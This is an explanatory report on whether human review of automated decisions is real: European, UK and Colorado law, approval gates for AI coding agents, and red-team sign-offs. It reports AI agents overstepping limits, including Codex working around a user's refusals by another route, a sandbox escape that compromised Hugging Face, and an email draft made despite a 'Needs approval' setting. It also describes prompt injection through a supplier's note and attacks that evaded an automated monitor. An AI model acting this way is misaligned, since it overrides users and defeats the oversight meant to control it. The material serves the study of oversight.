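Regulators and courts rarely see a measured catch rate, so they have to judge a review step on other evidence. Their judgment matters because many laws impose extra duties on decisions that a machine makes alone. For example, those duties might cost the benefits agency $20 for each automated refusal, while a clerk on $30 an hour who spends 49 seconds on a refusal costs about 40 cents. If the clerk's click is enough to avoid the duties, the agency saves money by adding a reviewer who checks nothing. Such laws therefore need a test for telling real reviewers from token ones.

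### The word "solely" in European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Organisations may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. They must then provide safeguards, which normally include the right to contest the decision and have a human step in.

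Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines issued before the GDPR took effect in 2018, European data protection authorities said that an organisation can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, so one click from a person isn't enough. They said that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

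The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for suspected fraud. Uber's software flagged suspicious accounts. Uber said that a specialist team in Kraków then investigated, and that two team members had to agree before a driver lost access. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021. The appeal court ruled against Uber, finding that it hadn't shown enough about these employees' qualifications and knowledge, and that their part seemed little more than symbolic.

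In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated a score for a woman, and a lender then refused her a loan. When she asked how the score worked, SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that people would otherwise have a gap in their protection, because the lender that made the formal decision usually couldn't explain the score.

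The ruling makes it harder for a company to avoid responsibility because someone else signed off on the decision, but the evidence that the bank "draws strongly" on the score was weak. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. That is an agreement rate, and it has the same weakness as an approval rate. Bank staff may have refused because of the score, or they may have refused anyway because of the unpaid debts that lowered it.

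### "Red" candidates in Britain

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which Parliament added through a 2025 act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In March 2026 the British data protection regulator, the ICO, published findings on employers' use of automated recruitment tools, including a chapter on this test titled *Meaningful human involvement*. The ICO examines whether a human can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

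The ICO concluded from the evidence that employers were, in practice, using their hiring tools to make solely automated decisions. Most of the employers had told the ICO that the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose candidates by hand.

An ICO case study describes a manager who can see each candidate's answers along with a "red", "amber" or "green" score. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager had full access to the answers and submitted the rejections.

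This means one manager can carry out real review and rubber-stamping in the same afternoon, and an average review time would hide it. Suppose a manager spends six minutes on each of 40 green candidates, two minutes on each of 60 amber ones and three seconds on each of 100 red ones. The average is nearly two minutes per candidate, even though half of them got only three seconds. An auditor should split the times by score before averaging them. Most of the re-review should go to the red candidates, because any good candidate the tool scored badly will be among them.

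The ICO also rejects the argument that helping to design the scoring counts as human involvement. The design work was done long before anyone applied, so it couldn't change the result for a particular person.

The ICO lets employers who fail the test either involve a person meaningfully in every candidate's decision or automate the decisions openly, with the legal safeguards. For an employer with thousands of applicants, open automation may be more honest than having a manager glance at red scores. It also weakens the incentive to fake a review, but some incentive remains because the safeguards cost money.

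### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, whether or not their decisions are fully automated. These include many systems used in hiring, lending and public benefits. The EU has postponed the requirement for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in products that other safety laws already cover from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

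Article 14 requires developers to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

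Much of this concerns what the overseer is able to do, which a developer can document without testing what the overseer catches. The article also requires oversight to be effective, and a regulator could read that as requiring evidence from actual use. But it sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch and prescribes no method for measuring that share.

### Colorado's presumption

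Colorado will require companies to prove that their reviewers think for themselves. The governor signed the state's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act in May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and public benefits, among other things. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, describes the act as narrower than the 2024 law it replaces and centred on transparency and disclosure.

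The act applies only where an AI output "materially influences" the decision. Under the statutory definition, set out in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. An employer could therefore try to escape the act by saying that its recruiter saw the score but gave it little weight, a claim that would be hard for anyone outside the company to disprove.

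On 19 November 2026, the attorney general adopted rules that address this defence. Under Rule 6.2, the state presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if it produced "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the company reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process" (quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*). If the recruiter saw the score, the employer therefore has to show that it did not materially influence the decision.

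The evidence that can rebut the presumption is mostly about the person who decided:

- They carried out "an independent review or analysis of substantial information" other than the AI's output.
- They had the time reasonably necessary to do this.
- They had the authority to conduct their own review.
- They had the expertise to understand what they were reviewing.
- The employer "made a decision that was not consistent with" the AI's output.

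In an example from the rules, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score while deciding, but evidence of the review would probably rebut it. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer has nothing to rebut the presumption with.

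In the example, doing the review is effectively separate from being able to prove it. A manager who interviewed everyone but kept no notes could be in nearly as weak a position as one who interviewed nobody. Many employers may be in that position, since Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they decided on a candidate.

The time requirement would be the easiest to check. If the rules applied to the benefits agency, the clerk's 49 seconds per claim would be strong evidence against the agency.

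An employer could avoid the presumption by hiding the score until the recruiter has decided, which would also prevent anchoring. But the act would still apply if software discarded half the applicants before the recruiter saw the rest, because an output that narrows the options affects the outcome.

### The second review

Colorado also lets rejected people ask for a human review. The employer must explain the tool's role within 30 days of the rejection. If the person asks for a review, the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish. According to Staney, AI "may not assist" in this second review.

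*Colorado's New AI Law* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Venable, says the act requires the reviewer to be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the relevant evidence and not simply default to the AI's output. But the employer has to provide the review only as far as is "commercially reasonable", a phrase the act doesn't define.

For an auditor, these reviews would work much like appeals. A reversal usually means that the first reviewer missed an error or added one, but many people with a good case never ask for a review. The second reviewer may also know what the AI recommended, so this isn't a blinded re-review.

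### What the Colorado rules can do for now

The rules were adopted but not yet final when Staney wrote on 3 December. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, companies have 60 days to cure a violation, and people who lose a job or a loan get no new right to sue. The presumption also determines only whether the act covers a tool. An employer that fails to rebut it must give the applicant notices and a review, but that failure doesn't prove the employer discriminated.

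A lawsuit against the 2024 law by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may delay enforcement further. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge barred penalties and investigations for any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. xAI must file that request within 28 days of the final adoption of rules under the 2024 law or any replacement, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

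Staney reads the pause as covering the new act. That may be right, since the timetable mentions replacement laws, but the Denver Gazette says the order protects companies from enforcement over violations "of the 2024 law". An employer that skips its record-keeping in January is relying on Staney's broader reading.

### Objections from both sides

Business groups say that Colorado's presumption punishes good reviewers. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected in October, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to a draft that applied the presumption when the decision matched the AI's output. Crenshaw argues that a trained reviewer may independently reach the same answer as the tool, so the draft confused correlation with causation and removed a reason to have humans review anything.

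The objection is right that agreement in a single case is almost no evidence that the tool influenced the recruiter. If a tool and a recruiter each judge candidates correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82% of candidates (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) even if the recruiter never sees a score. But the presumption only decides who has to produce the evidence, and the employer has the interview notes and log files. The objection is stronger for small employers, which may review candidates carefully but write little down.

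Crenshaw would prefer the state to consider whether other information played a "significantly larger role" than the AI's output. That test would be hard to apply because people are poor judges of how much a number has influenced them. One of the department's August drafts included a better form of evidence, a judgment that the reviewer recorded before the AI's output was available.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants a higher threshold. CCIA (2026) contrasts Colorado's act with California's regulations, which also take effect on 1 January 2027 but apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that, to stay outside California's rules, a company needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other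 relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Because meeting these conditions exempts a Californian company from the rules on automated decisions, it has more to gain from a reviewer who looks independent. California's ban on blaming the AI in court may also make having a human reviewer more attractive.

By contrast, the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked Colorado for stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the October hearing. When California narrowed its own definition in 2025, consumer and labour groups objected that companies could avoid the rules by giving a human a nominal role in the decision. Colorado's presumption partly addresses that objection, but it doesn't help an applicant who never learns that a tool was involved, because the employer is the first to judge whether the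 act applies.

### What the tests leave unmeasured

| Test | What the reviewer needs | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as European authorities read it | Authority, competence and attention to all the relevant data | How much time is enough |
| UK Article 22A | Real influence over each decision, with the authority and competence to alter it | Whether the influence makes decisions better |
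| EU AI Act, Article 14 | An understanding of the system and the power to disregard or stop it | What the person does in practice |
| California's regulations | The ability to interpret the output, other relevant information and authority to change the decision | How many errors the reviewer finds |
| Colorado's rules | Other substantial information, enough time, authority and expertise | Whether the reviewer's disagreements are right |

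None of these tests requires a measured catch rate. They are good at identifying reviews that can't work, such as a glance at a red score, but a reviewer can meet every condition and still miss most of the errors. In Taib and colleagues' breast-screening experiment, qualified readers with access to the full scans found far fewer of the cancers the AI missed when they read with it than when they read alone. Even a hospital's complete records of their training, time and authority wouldn't show that drop.

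Colorado's list comes closest to measuring results where it counts a decision that departs from the AI's output, but the effect depends on how the attorney general interprets it. On a narrow reading, the disputed decision itself must depart from the output. That is reasonable evidence, since a recruiter who hires someone the tool ranked last didn't follow the ranking. But an output can still influence a decision that departs from it, as when a clerk starts from the software's repayment figure and corrects it only partway.

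On a broad reading, an employer could cite past departures from the AI's rankings as proof that its recruiters use their own judgment. Recruiters could then reject a few highly ranked candidates each month just to create that evidence, much as clerks would override the AI just to meet a quota. The benefits agency's random clerk departs from the AI slightly more often than the careful one, so an investigator would have to re-review a sample of the departures to see how many were right.

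There are fair reasons not to demand a catch rate from everyone. A small employer can't easily plant 200 false scores among its applicants, and hiring decisions often have no agreed right answer to measure errors against. Benefits and billing decisions usually do, because a caseworker can establish what the rules required.

American bank regulators already doubted in 2011 that having people check a model is enough. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks that effective challenge to a model depends on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. They also told banks to track the results when staff overrode a model, and to treat overrides that consistently outperformed the model as a sign that it might need rebuilding. This tracking would show a bank whether its staff were right to disagree with the model, but the bank would still have to sample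 the outputs staff approved to find the errors they had missed.

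## Do approval gates for AI agents catch dangerous actions?

None of the legal tests requires a measured catch rate, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, has measured one for people who supervise AI agents. An *approval gate* is a point where an agent must wait for permission before it acts. Programmers who work with coding agents may face dozens or hundreds of these gates a day. In 2026 Anthropic had a research vendor show one dangerous command to each of more than a thousand testers, and about one in seven stopped it.

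### How a coding agent asks permission

A programmer gives Claude Code a task in ordinary words, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands on the programmer's computer. In Manual mode it pauses before most edits, commands and network requests. A typical prompt, shown in the documentation from Anthropic, has the heading "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands), the description "Run the test suite" and the command itself, `npm test`. The user can then choose one of four answers:

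- yes
- yes, and don't ask again for commands that start this way
- yes, and switch to auto mode
- no

The second answer saves an *allow-rule*, which also applies to later sessions in the same project. Users can also write rules by hand, including "deny" rules, which block a command and override the other rules, and "ask" rules, which always prompt the user. But the rules match a command's text, not its effect, so a rule against one way of deleting files may not stop another.

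Two other modes remove most prompts. In bypass mode, which Anthropic recommends only on isolated machines, the agent acts almost without checks. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the riskier actions and blocks those it judges dangerous, such as sending secrets outside the company or wiping cloud storage. The agent receives the reason and usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode by default on every plan.

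Many users had turned off some or all of the prompts before that. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for Bash by hand, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed general-purpose tools such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. An auditor should read the settings files before the approval log, since a broad allow-rule keeps the riskiest commands out of the log.

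### 97% of prompts and 61% of plans

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that many users click without reading. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. An approval rate can't show how many dangerous commands users catch.

Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent offers before it starts work, so they are willing to disagree with it. But the two rates measure different things. Users reject a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and telling the agent what to change, and they may dislike the approach without seeing any danger in it. People who ask for a plan have also chosen to discuss the work first. The 39% is good evidence that users read plans, but it only weakly suggests that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

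### One dangerous command

The planted-error test avoids these problems because the experimenters knew which command was dangerous. The research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if they did. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated check.

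The company reports that the testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%) and the check blocked 937 (89%). It also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked six that the check allowed. The other cells in this table are calculated from those figures.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
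| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having these testers review the commands that the automated check let through would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. The testers caught only about 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 13.6% of all commands, so the testers and the check tended to miss the same ones. A company that has a person review commands after the software may gain very little from the second review.

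The testers also did worse as their sessions went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's results stayed flat. Fading attention and the rarity of real danger would both produce such a drop. Part of it could also arise because people who click quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

Anthropic had an interest in the result. It published the figures a week before it made auto mode the default, and it advertises that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes. The company also supplied the check that it compared with the testers, and that check probably already looks for commands that are "clearly dangerous". The check did worse on harder material. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted.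 With so few cases, the true share could be from about 9% to 30%.

The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than a programmer working on a live product. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. It is hard to tell which effect was stronger, but even if programmers working on their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only 41%.

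The test has another gap because Anthropic gives no false rejection rate for the testers. It does give one for the earlier version of the check, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, a check with these rates would stop about eight of them and block about 40 harmless ones. Most of its alarms would be false, but that matters less than it would at the benefits agency because the agent can usually find another way to do the job.

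People do sometimes catch an agent's mistakes. Some of the 52 real actions were in the collection because an employee had refused them at an approval prompt, and a human reviewer at the UK AI Security Institute stopped an agent's harmful change. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

### The flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only data from account holders who had agreed to let the company analyse it. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a database that customers rely on would score 7 for severity. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm of at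 least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested. Manual approval also did worse at every other level of severity the company tested.

This is weaker evidence than the test with planted commands, because nobody assigned the sessions to a mode at random. Careful users may switch to manual approval when the work is dangerous. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, normally uses auto mode but checks each step by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure, according to a collection of customer accounts that Anthropic published (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). His manual sessions could cause more serious harm than his automatic ones even if he reviewed them perfectly.

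The percentages also count only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the pipeline flagged 100 manual ones and 300 automatic ones. Then about six manual sessions and seven automatic ones would have caused serious unrequested harm, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. The pipeline could flag more automatic sessions because they run longer, or because it flags attempts that the check later blocked. To rule this out, an auditor would need the number of sessions in each mode and the share that the pipeline flagged.

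### What programmers say they do

Programmers give a more favourable account of their own checking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 people who use AI agents in software work and a survey of 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% believed that they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third also said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate.

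The survey isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 13.6%, because it covered different people and volunteers with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. It does suggest that programmers divide their attention sensibly, since about three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If they do, they may be better at catching an obvious deletion than a dangerous command that looks routine.

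One interviewee reported refusing several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals, and an approval log wouldn't show this problem. An auditor who plants a dangerous request should therefore keep following the agent after the user refuses it, just as the benefits agency should follow a stopped claim to the end. The auditor shouldn't count the refusal as a catch if the agent reaches the same harmful result another way.

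### What the prompt leaves out

In many cases of damage, nobody reviewed the action. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents deleting, overwriting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, some of which were also among the 80, the approval prompt didn't include enough information for the user to decide.

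These reports can't yield a catch rate, because few people complain in public about a deletion that a prompt prevented. They do show how even a careful user can approve a dangerous action. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. If a malicious package has put a hidden instruction there to read the user's passwords, the user can't discover it by reading the prompt, however carefully.

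A command that is harmless by itself can also be harmful because of what came before it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable, so the user has no reason to refuse.

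The researchers had 80 volunteers each decide 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
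| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Giving reviewers more information helped a great deal. It is less certain that stating the consequence adds anything to a full log. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points in favour of stating it, but the plausible range included no difference. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, compared with perhaps one in a thousand in ordinary work. If reviewers' error rates stayed the same in ordinary work, those shown the consequence summary instead of the short description would stop about 0.3 more unsafe requests and refuse about 59 more safe ones per thousand requests.

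The longer prompts would also be impractical at every step. A programmer who gets 200 prompts a day and takes 33 seconds on each would spend almost two hours a day on them. Using the longer prompts only for the five or ten actions a day that could do lasting damage would take less than six minutes.

### Letting users write the rules

People who tire of approval prompts could instead decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had set, and the other seven went beyond what anyone had asked, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

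One group had to approve every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the person. The third group wrote its own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| How the group gave permission | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
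|---|---|---|
| Approved each action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Decided what a model referred to them | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Wrote rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and they usually said yes when asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. After correction for multiple comparisons, the group did reliably worse than the people asked to approve each action, but not reliably worse than the second group. All three groups felt about equally in control.

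Even the weakest of these groups did far better than Anthropic's testers. Seven of the 18 actions were unrequested, so there were many to catch, and the session was too short for anyone to get into the habit of clicking approve. The prompts also described each action in plain language, with the recipient or the price. But some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveller might want a lounge pass. In the first group, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

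In the second group, the model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but users approved them 46% of the time. This result weakens the case for the popular idea that software should sort the actions and people should decide the doubtful ones. Yan also cites a stress test in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond deliberately ambiguous instructions. Such a system can therefore catch at most the actions its software flags, and it catches fewer when users approve some of those.

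### Who bears the loss after a click

When an agent deletes a project, the loss falls first on whoever owned the files, whether or not anyone approved the deletion. The loss is often permanent. Among the incidents and exploits for which Zhong and colleagues knew the outcome, 40% could not be fully recovered from. But if the user approved the deletion, the agent's maker can point out that the user agreed, whereas otherwise the user could complain that the agent acted on its own.

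In August 2026, Anthropic's security documentation told users, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." This makes checking the user's job, and Anthropic's own testers failed at it 86% of the time. It doesn't settle who would pay in a lawsuit, which would depend on the terms of service and the law. Inside a company, the employer will usually have to answer to its customers and may in turn hold the engineer who approved the action responsible. That engineer might expect a label like Amazon's "user error."

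By the standards used for the benefits agency, manual approval of every command has a poor catch rate and gives the approver some of the blame. That alone is weak evidence about why the gate exists. Anthropic's response is better evidence, because it published the result and changed the default. A company that mainly wanted users to take the blame would have had little reason to remove the approval step. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to remove it, since agents that wait less get more work done.

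An employer is in a different position. If a bank's managers know these figures but still require engineers to approve every command, and tell customers that a human authorises each change, they should have to show either that their own engineers do better or that the approval step serves some other purpose.

The bank could find out by copying Anthropic's method and adding unusual but harmless commands to measure false rejections. It should place the planted prompts at random points in a session, so that a fall in the catch rate can't be caused by differences between fast and slow clickers. If engineers stopped 14 out of 100, their true catch rate would probably be between 9% and 22%. Each of Anthropic's testers saw only one planted command, which is enough to judge a group but far too little to judge an individual, so the bank shouldn't discipline an engineer for missing one.

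### Better places for a gate

Designers can remove approval gates, move them, or have software make the approval decisions. Each choice can let dangerous actions through in a different way, so an auditor should plant a different kind of error to test each one.

| Design | What the person decides | How harm gets through | What to plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt for each action | Every command | The user clicks from habit. | A dangerous command late in a long session |
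| A sandbox with few prompts | What the agent can reach | The harm happens inside the sandbox, or the user switches it off. | A request to run a dangerous command outside the sandbox |
| Approval of plans | The approach | The agent departs from the plan. | A sound plan with one dangerous step |
| A prompt for irreversible actions | The few actions that nobody can undo | The software treats a permanent action as reversible. | A permanent deletion inside a routine script |
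| An automated check that refers cases to a person | The doubtful cases | The check allows the action, or the person does. | Errors for the check and errors for the person |

A *sandbox* is a closed-off part of a computer where the agent can work freely but can't reach anything else. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* recommends sandboxes to both reduce interruptions and improve security. They also have the advantage of not depending on anyone's attention. But sandboxes get in the way of legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of sandboxes that were too strict for the task or too loose to protect the files inside, and some users turned the sandbox off because of repeated requests to step outside it.

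Users already seem to pay attention when they approve plans, and people are good at judging whether a plan is what they wanted. But a plan only describes what the agent is supposed to do, and several people whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had seen agents do more than they had asked. In Claude Code, approving a plan can also put the session into auto mode, so the user may not make another decision for hours. Plan approval therefore needs to be combined with some other protection.

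Limiting prompts to irreversible actions gives the best ratio of dangerous prompts to harmless ones. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and 20 of the 1,000, including the dangerous one, can't be undone. The user then sees 20 prompts instead of 1,000, which leaves time to read them, and the share that are dangerous rises from 0.1% to 5%. Salerno and colleagues also suggest that a prompt should show whether the user can undo the action and how.

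The difficulty is making the other 980 actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect what each command did and undo it. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still held aside, so the user could refuse them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer interruptions than the usual arrangement, and the agents succeeded just as often.

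With this approach, a person must still read the final list of changes, and a tired user may accept it as readily as any prompt. The approach also covers only files. Sending an email or leaking a password can't be undone, so those actions need a gate before they happen. YoloFS therefore asks the user before an agent reads a sensitive file for the first time.

Some of Anthropic's customers have arrived at a similar arrangement on their own. Vorwerck reports that an engineering manager at Garner Health, a health technology company, uses auto mode but doesn't let it approve messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Nuro's engineers also entirely block the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Anthropic chose these customers, so their satisfaction is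 poor evidence that the arrangement works. Their choice of where to keep a human is more interesting, because they could have removed that gate too.

### When software replaces the click

Anthropic now says that in auto mode a separate model "reviews actions instead of you". If that model allows an agent to delete a customer database, no person has approved the deletion. At most, the user chose auto mode, and many users won't have chosen it because it is now the default.

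Kunsman, the Gusto engineer, thinks that "you're still responsible for what happens". Anthropic similarly warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. After an accident, people would therefore argue about whether the engineer should have used auto mode, rather than whether the engineer should have refused a command. That could be fairer, because a person can think properly about one choice of mode, but not about the two-hundredth prompt of the day. Blaming the engineer is less fair if an administrator chose the mode for everyone.

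The software vendor now supplies both the agent and the reviewer, and it can measure how often the reviewer fails. California's ban on blaming the AI would stop the vendor from arguing in a civil case there that the agent had acted autonomously, but the vendor could still try to show that the customer had ignored the advice about live systems.

It might also try to show that the user had given permission in conversation. Anthropic found that in most of the dangerous actions the earlier check let through, the software had detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the check might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The session record then contains a sentence that looks like approval. An auditor should ask whether the user named the particular action, which is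 the standard Anthropic's current documentation sets for lifting a block.

Sometimes users don't know that software has replaced them as the reviewer. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found that the commercial ones mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and automated review that users could barely see or control. In the Claude chatbot, they set a permission to "Needs approval", and Claude still created an email draft without asking. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user with that setting would reasonably believe that nothing could happen without their approval. The auditor should first test whether the gate prompts the user, then whether the user pays attention to the prompts.

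An organisation that lets software approve an agent's actions can keep people accountable by naming who controls that software. One person would decide which systems the agent may access in auto mode. Another would repeat the planted-error test whenever the vendor changes the model, with the authority to switch auto mode off if the catch rate fell. Both can act to prevent dangerous actions, which the engineer clicking "yes" could rarely do.

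## When does a red-team sign-off catch problems before release?

A red team tries to make a system fail before its developer releases it. A *red-team sign-off* is the team's statement afterwards that the developer may release or use the system. Suppose the benefits agency hires a red team before every major software update. The clerk makes 10,000 decisions a month, while the red team signs off perhaps four times a year.

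Four sign-offs are too few for a useful approval rate. Even if one update in four deserved refusal on average, there would be a 32% chance that none of this year's four did, so a team that approved all of them may have been right every time. The rate also doesn't show when the team caught a problem and insisted that the developer fix it before release, because the repaired release counts as an approval.

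The red team also depends on the people it is checking. The developer usually decides which version and logs the testers see, how long they have, and whether to hire them again. After an accident, the developer can say that outside experts approved the release, even if the test was poor.

### What to look at instead of a rate

| Evidence | What suggests real testing | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
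| Access and time | The testers choose what to examine and can use the same tools and logs as the developer's own safety staff. | People with good access can still miss flaws. |
| Fixes | Dated records connect a tester's finding to a change in the system. | The testers may have found only the easy flaws. |
| Retests | The repaired system resists attacks that the developer has never seen. | Real attackers may try something else. |
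| Delays and refusals | A release date moved because a tester objected. | The developer may have had another reason to wait. |
| Published dissent | The testers disagree with the developer in public and in their own words. | The disagreement may come too late to affect the release. |
| Power to overrule | A refusal stands unless a named person overrules it in writing. | Nobody knows whether the rule works until somebody refuses. |

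A costly release delay after a tester objects is the strongest of these signs that the developer wanted more than a signature. The lack of such a delay is much weaker evidence that the developer wanted only a signature, because testers may never refuse to sign off if the developer fixes flaws early.

When the testing happens matters too. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its models had escaped their sandbox during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A sign-off at release would have come after the damage. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, cites this incident in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) to argue that outsiders need access throughout development. Apollo gains from this argument because it does this kind of work, but the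 order of events supports it.

### Apollo's retest of auto mode

Apollo also tested the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode, the one that stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. Anthropic says that in a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the check, along with recommendations. Anthropic then changed the check, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public or private.

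Apollo tested the new version on a second set of attacks, which Anthropic never had access to. A developer who has seen an attack may block only that attack, so testing whether a repair works more widely requires unseen attacks. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

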